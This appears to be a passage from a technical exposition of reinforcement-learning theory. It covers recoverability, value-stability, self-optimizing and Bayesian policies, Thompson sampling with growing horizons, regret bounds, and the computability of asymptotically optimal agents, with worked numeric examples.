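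The bounds can still be far too high for a particular environment. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2. This gives a bound of about 180 million steps, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case, but PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Calculating the effective horizon requires a complete description of the environment, so it is mainly useful for explaining results afterward. It also does not account for generalization, where a learner applies what worked in one state to similar states. The original definition covers only deterministic environments, but *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to environments with random transitions.

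## When the influence of an action never ends

A machine has a lever and two buttons, red and blue. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 1 if the learner last pressed red and 0 if it last pressed blue. Pressing a button gives 0. Suppose the learner presses blue at step 1 and then only pulls the lever. Its reward at step 1,000,000 still depends on its first action, so the machine has no finite memory length. But the learner can correct the mistake at any time by pressing red, which takes one step.

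In Heaven and Hell, and against the adversary that remembers one action and punishes it until the end of the run, an action also affects every later reward, but the learner can never correct it. Memory length therefore does not distinguish the machine from these two environments. Most guarantees so far assumed that an action's influence ends or fades. It is an open question here whether they needed that assumption, or only the learner's resulting ability to recover from a bad action with little loss of reward.

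### Self-optimizing policies and two conditions for recovery

Ryabko and Hutter study this question for long-run average reward in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*. Let V*(ν) be the best long-run average reward in environment ν. A policy is *self-optimizing* for a class of environments if, in every environment ν of the class and with probability 1,

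(r₁ + … + r_T)/T → V*(ν) as T → ∞.

The learner isn't told which environment it is in, but in the long run it must average as much reward per step as a learner that was told at the start.

An environment is *recoverable* if, after every history that can occur in it, some policy satisfies, with probability 1,

lim sup (r₁ + … + r_T)/T = V̄*(ν),

where V̄*(ν) is the highest upper limit that any policy reaches from the start. The upper limit (lim sup) is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. No finite run of actions may put that level out of reach, but the recovery may take any amount of time.

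*Value-stability* limits the cost of recovery. Let r*ᵢ be the expected reward of an optimal policy at step i. An environment is value-stable if, after every history up to step k, some policy satisfies, for all n,

P( (r*ₖ + … + r*ₖ₊ₙ) − (rₖ + … + rₖ₊ₙ) > d(k, ε) + nε ) ≤ φ(n, ε),

where d(k, ε)/k tends to 0 as k grows and the sum of φ(n, ε) over all n is finite, for every ε above 0.

Ryabko and Hutter explain the formula with two people. Person A takes k possibly bad actions and then finds out how the environment works, while person B acts optimally from the start. After step k, A may fall behind B by up to d(k, ε) to recover from those actions, plus ε per step for bad luck. A larger shortfall must be improbable, and the same bound on its probability must hold for every history.

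### What recovery costs

When the reward function is fixed and depends only on the last m actions, A can copy B's actions after any history and lose at most 1 unit of expected reward in each of the first m steps and nothing after that, as in the finite-memory span lemma. If the noise is independent from step to step, φ(n, ε) shrinks exponentially with n by Hoeffding's inequality. The environment is therefore value-stable, with a recovery loss of at most m however large k is.

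Copying also works when influence fades, provided that a best long-run average exists. The loss adds up as in the batching argument. It stays bounded when influence fades geometrically. When influence fades like 1/j² or 1/j^1.5, the loss grows like ln k or √k, respectively, which is still small compared with k. When influence fades like 1/j, the loss can grow in proportion to k, so the argument fails.

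The machine with two buttons is value-stable with a recovery cost of 1, although its memory is unlimited. Ryabko and Hutter give a richer example with an infinite row of arms, numbered from 0. The learner can play the current arm, move up one arm, or return to arm 0. If it moves up ten arms and then plays for a million steps, its rewards still depend on those ten moves, so no finite m is enough. There may be no best arm, since the arms could keep improving, but an optimal policy can climb so slowly that at step t it has reached at most arm √t. A learner that has wasted k steps can therefore return to arm 0 and catch up in about √k moves, which is about 1,000 after a million wasted steps.

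If the learner can move down only one arm at a time, the environment is still recoverable but may not be value-stable. Suppose arm 0 always gives a reward of 1 and every other arm gives 0. After k moves up, the learner needs k moves down before it earns anything.

Ryabko and Hutter prove that finite MDPs are also value-stable if some policy keeps visiting every state. Passive environments, such as sequence prediction, are value-stable too.

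### One policy for a countable list of environments

A class is *countable* if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The environments that a computer program can simulate form a countable class. Every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy. Ryabko and Hutter (2006) first proved this in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, and their later paper added the weaker result, described below, for recoverable environments.

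If the environments have no randomness, the policy works roughly as follows:

1. Take the first environment on the list that fits the history as the current hypothesis. Play its best policy until the average reward is within ε of the best average possible under that hypothesis.
2. Find an environment that also fits the history but has a higher best average. Try to reach that average by playing the best policy for this rival.
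3. If the rewards fall short, discard the rival and choose another. If they don't, return to step 1 with a smaller ε and test the same rival again later.

The hypothesis and the rival have different best averages, so after finitely many rounds the history contradicts one of them. If the history contradicts the hypothesis, the learner moves on to the next environment that fits the history. Eventually the learner settles on the true environment or one it cannot tell apart from it. It never stops testing rivals, but the tests take up a shrinking share of the total reward.

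In step 3, a true rival may give little reward at first because the learner starts from a bad situation. The learner must therefore allow a shortfall of d(k, ε), the reward lost during recovery, before it discards the rival. If d(k, ε) is small compared with k, this allowance barely affects the average reward.

When rewards are random, a history rarely rules out an environment completely, so the learner computes the ratio of the history's probability under each environment to its probability under a weighted mixture of all of them. It drops an environment when this ratio falls below a threshold, and it lowers the threshold over time so that it does not permanently exclude the true environment.

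### What fails without the conditions

Ryabko and Hutter show that a recovery loss proportional to k is too large. In their example, with the rewards halved to stay between 0 and 1, action A always gives 1/2. In environment s, action B gives 1 if the learner has played A at least s times and has at some point played B more times in a row than it has played A in total. Otherwise B gives 0. In one further environment, number 0, B always gives 0.

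This is the waiting example, except that the wait grows with the number of A's played. A learner that has played A 1,000 times must play B more than 1,000 times in a row before it can get the higher reward. However often this fails, some environment with a larger s still fits the history. To succeed in all of these environments, the learner has to keep trying runs of B's longer than its total number of A's so far. In environment 0, its average reward is below 1/4 at the end of each such run, while always playing A would average 1/2. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for this class.

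Every environment in the example is recoverable, however. After each failed run, the learner can play A until its average reward is almost 1/2 again before the next attempt. The average then swings between nearly 1/2 and less than 1/4, but the upper limit of the average is 1/2. Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of recoverable environments, some policy reaches the best upper limit in this way. If environment 0 is removed from the class, a self-optimizing policy exists because long enough runs of B are then certain to succeed, so value-stability is sufficient but not necessary for such a policy to exist.

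Countability also matters. In the coin-flip example for bandits, each fixed sequence of flips is an environment with m = 0 and no recovery cost. But there are uncountably many sequences, and for any deterministic learner, including UCB, there is one that defeats it at every step. Ryabko and Hutter use the same argument for predicting a sequence of observations. They leave open what could replace countability in general. The set of finite MDPs with arbitrary real-valued probabilities is also uncountable, yet known algorithms can learn those without traps.

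For environments with traps, Ryabko and Hutter define a *worst-case optimal value*, the highest average reward that remains attainable no matter what finite history came before. If a wrong first action lowers every later reward from 1 to 0.9, this value is 0.9. Under a condition similar to value-stability, a single policy can attain at least this value in every environment of a countable class. In Heaven and Hell the value is 0, so the guarantee is trivial.

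### When a Bayesian policy is good enough

The policy above is hand-designed to alternate between hypotheses. A Bayesian learner instead gives each environment ν a prior weight w_ν and maximizes expected reward under the weighted mixture. Hutter (2002) proves that the Bayesian policy is self-optimizing for every countable class that has a self-optimizing policy.

The proof for a run of T steps is short. Suppose some policy falls short of the best expected total reward by Δ_ν in environment ν. The Bayesian policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is at most Σ w_ν Δ_ν. Its shortfall cannot be negative in any environment, so in the true environment μ it is at most

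(Σ w_ν Δ_ν)/w_μ.

If Δ_ν/T tends to 0 in every environment, so does this bound divided by T. But dividing by w_μ can make the bound large in a finite run. For example, with 100 equally weighted environments and a policy that loses 1,000 units in each, the bound for the Bayesian policy is 100,000 units.

For finite classes of MDPs without traps, Hutter obtains an average shortfall of order T^(−1/3), which is 0.01 per step over a million steps, ignoring constant factors. His comparison policy acts at random for about T^(2/3) steps and then follows the model it has estimated. The constants can be very large because random actions may rarely reach some states. With ten states, two actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, his argument guarantees only about a one in 500 billion chance of reaching a given state within nine steps.

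In this version, the Bayesian policy depends on the length of the run. To get a single policy for an endless run, Hutter gives the reward at step t a discount weight γₜ, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. His result for MDPs requires γₜ₊₁/γₜ to tend to 1. The weights 1/t² satisfy this. Geometric weights γᵗ do not, and a Bayesian learner that uses them may never find exploration worthwhile.

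*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of this problem. One arm gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of n others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the Bayesian learner always plays the first arm, while Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one. If Thompson sampling leaves each bad arm after one try, it loses about 500 units of reward in total. The Bayesian learner loses 0.001 per step forever, so its loss reaches 500 after 500,000 steps and keeps growing.

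Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, shows that in very general classes of environments, an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent behave very badly, because the agent does not explore enough to overcome it.

### Thompson sampling in general environments

In a general environment, Thompson sampling draws a complete environment from the posterior distribution, follows the best discounted policy for that environment for one planning horizon, and then draws again. For general discount weights, the horizon at step t is the number of steps after which less than a fraction ε of the remaining weight is left. The learner slowly reduces ε over time. (This horizon is unrelated to the effective horizon that measures how hard a task is for random exploration.)

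A learner that keeps the same sample for a whole horizon can run long experiments. Suppose it considers it equally likely that B gives a reward after ten steps of waiting and that B never gives one. With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, a horizon lasts 90 steps. If B can give a reward, the learner first sees it after about 100 steps on average. If the learner drew a new sample at every step, it would need 11 samples in a row that favor B, which would take about 4,100 steps on average.

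Leike and colleagues prove that, in every countable class, the expected gap between the learner's discounted value and the best discounted value available from its current history tends to 0. They call this *asymptotic optimality in mean*. The guarantee doesn't require recoverability, but it is weak in environments with traps, because once the learner is in hell, every action is equally good and the gap is 0. A learner with this property may even have to enter traps to check whether they contain a reward.

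Low regret therefore requires a further condition. Leike and colleagues also call it recoverability, but they define it in terms of discounted value:

supremum over all policies π of | E*[V*ₜ] − E^π[V*ₜ] | → 0 as t → ∞.

Here V*ₜ is the best discounted value from step t onward, scaled to between 0 and 1. E* averages over histories in which the learner acted optimally before step t, and E^π averages over histories in which it followed π. In words, once t is large, a learner that follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best one must do almost as well from then on as a learner that acted optimally throughout.

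If the environment satisfies this condition and the discount weights are suitable, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. Regret here is the difference between the total undiscounted reward of the best policy that knows the environment and that of Thompson sampling, so it extends complete policy regret to policies that react to observations.

Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the environment can have linear regret if it maximizes discounted reward. Suppose the first action permanently commits the learner to either a reward of 0.6 at every step or a reward of 1 for ten steps and 0 forever after. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of the total discounted weight, so the learner chooses the second option. Over a million steps it earns 10 instead of 600,000.

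### Why the horizon should grow, but not too fast

Leike and colleagues require discount weights that are always positive, never increase, and have a horizon that grows more slowly than t. If some steps had zero or very low weight, the learner could waste them and lose almost no discounted reward, although those steps count fully toward regret. If the horizon grew in proportion to t, a single experiment could take up a fixed fraction of the run.

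Geometric discounting meets all three requirements, but its horizon never grows, which makes the recoverability condition very strict. In the waiting example with m = 10 and γ = 0.95, a learner that has just played A can get a value of at most 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, compared with 1 for one that has played only B's. This 0.40 difference is the same at step 100 and step 1,000,000, so the condition fails, even though the learner loses at most ten units of reward while recovering. At γ = 0.95 the optimal policy still plays B, but at γ = 0.9 it plays A forever and has linear regret.

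Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which make the horizon grow like √t. With these weights, the difference in the waiting example is about 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000. They also note that, with any growing horizon, a finite POMDP satisfies their condition if the learner can always get back to the states that matter.

The table gives approximate horizons for ε = 0.01. (For the middle row, the formula in the paper appears to omit a factor of 2, which the table restores.)

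| Discount weight at step t | Horizon at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 | Grows more slowly than t? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99ᵗ | 459 | 459 | Yes, as it never grows |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 940 | 9,200 | Yes |
| 1/(t(t + 1)) | 990,000 | 99,000,000 | No |

A growing horizon also helps a planner that cannot choose a suitable γ in advance. In the waiting example, a planner that knows the rules and uses the weights e^(−√t)/√t starts with A and switches to B when the weight m steps ahead (ten in the example) is at least half the current weight.

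| m | Step of the first B | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61 | 30 |
| 100 | About 5,300 | About 2,650 |
| 1,000 | About 520,000 | About 260,000 |

The regret is finite for every m, but it grows roughly as m²/4. A discounting planner that knew m could choose γ high enough to play B from the start. A growing horizon doesn't help if the irreversible decision comes early, when the horizon is still short. In the example with a permanent first choice, these weights put about 92% of their total on the first ten steps, so the planner still takes the short-lived reward.

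The last row of the first table is a known limit case. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call a policy *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its discounted value and the optimal value tends to 0 on average over time. With discount weights 1/(t(t + 1)), no policy has this property in every deterministic environment that a program can simulate. In their proof, action A gives a reward of 1/2 and action B gives 1/4, but in some environments B gives 1 after the learner has played it from some step t to step 2t. A learner that keeps running such long trials of B loses a fixed share of value where B never improves, and one that stops running them misses the reward of 1 where B does improve. With geometric discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal policy exists. It explores at random in bursts of about ln t steps, starting a burst with probability 1/t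 at each step t.

### Convergence without a rate

None of the results for Thompson sampling in general environments includes a rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible for such large classes. The waiting example illustrates why. Suppose a countable class contains one waiting example for each m, plus an environment in which B never gives a reward. Every member is value-stable, so a self-optimizing policy exists for the class. One such policy plays A by default, but at each step t = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it starts a run of about √t B's, and it stays with B if B gives a reward.

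If B never gives a reward, this learner loses only about 1,200 units over a million steps on failed runs. If m = 100, it finds the reward after step 16,384, and its regret is about 8,300. But if m = 1,000, its first run that is long enough starts after step 1,048,576, so it receives less than 500,000 of the 999,000 units available in the first million steps.

Every learner has this problem for some m. Over a million steps, a deterministic learner that plays 250,000 B's in a row when B gives nothing loses 125,000 units of reward in the environment where B never gives any. If it doesn't play that many in a row, it gets at most 500,000 of the 750,000 units available when m = 250,000. In general, a deterministic learner has regret of at least T/8 in some environment in the class, and a randomized learner has at least T/16. For each fixed environment, average regret still tends to 0 because m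 stays the same while T grows. An unknown m can therefore rule out a sublinear bound for the whole class without ruling out a self-optimizing policy.

A learner that knows a bound on m can test B at a limited loss. For example, if it knows m is at most 1,000, it can play B 1,001 times and stay with it if it yields reward. If B never does, the learner loses about 500 units of reward by testing it, however long the run is.

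But a low recovery cost alone does not make learning fast. The combination lock with m = 30 has a recovery cost of at most 30, yet a learner will almost certainly not find its sequence in a million steps.

Finite MDPs allow explicit regret rates even when their memory is unlimited. With S states and diameter D, the UCRL2 bound described earlier is of order DS√(KT), up to logarithms. If the waiting example with m = 10 is treated as an MDP with 11 states and diameter 10, this is about 156,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) gives a sharper result for MDPs in which the learner can get from any state to any other. Its algorithm has regret K(M) log T plus terms that grow more slowly, where the constant K(M) depends on the environment M. No learner that performs well across the whole class can have a smaller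 constant. But this result, too, applies in the limit of long runs, and even the tests that determine when the algorithm explores are hard to compute in general.

### What a program can compute

The self-optimizing policies for general classes may also be impossible to compute. Ryabko and Hutter's policy requires the best average reward and the best policy for every environment on its list, and a Bayesian policy has to plan over a mixture of all those environments.

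Lattimore and Hutter show that no deterministic program is even weakly asymptotically optimal for the class of all deterministic environments that a program can simulate. For any such program, one can write an environment that simulates it and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the program would not choose. The program then earns nothing, although a reward of 1 is available at every step. A program with access to true randomness might avoid this, but they consider it unlikely.

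Leike's thesis shows that some weakly asymptotically optimal agent is *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses about the agent's next action that eventually settle on the right one, though the program may never be able to tell that they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses Thompson sampling in games between several learners, with a class of environments that a program can list if it has access to a special oracle. It proves that players whose policies are asymptotically optimal in mean converge to an equilibrium.

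Some smaller classes of environments do not require an oracle. Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a source of random numbers can carry out their exploring policy if another program can list all the environments in the class. Their example is the class of finite MDPs with deterministic transitions and rational rewards. This class includes every environment whose reward is a fixed, noiseless, rational-valued function of the last m actions, for any m.
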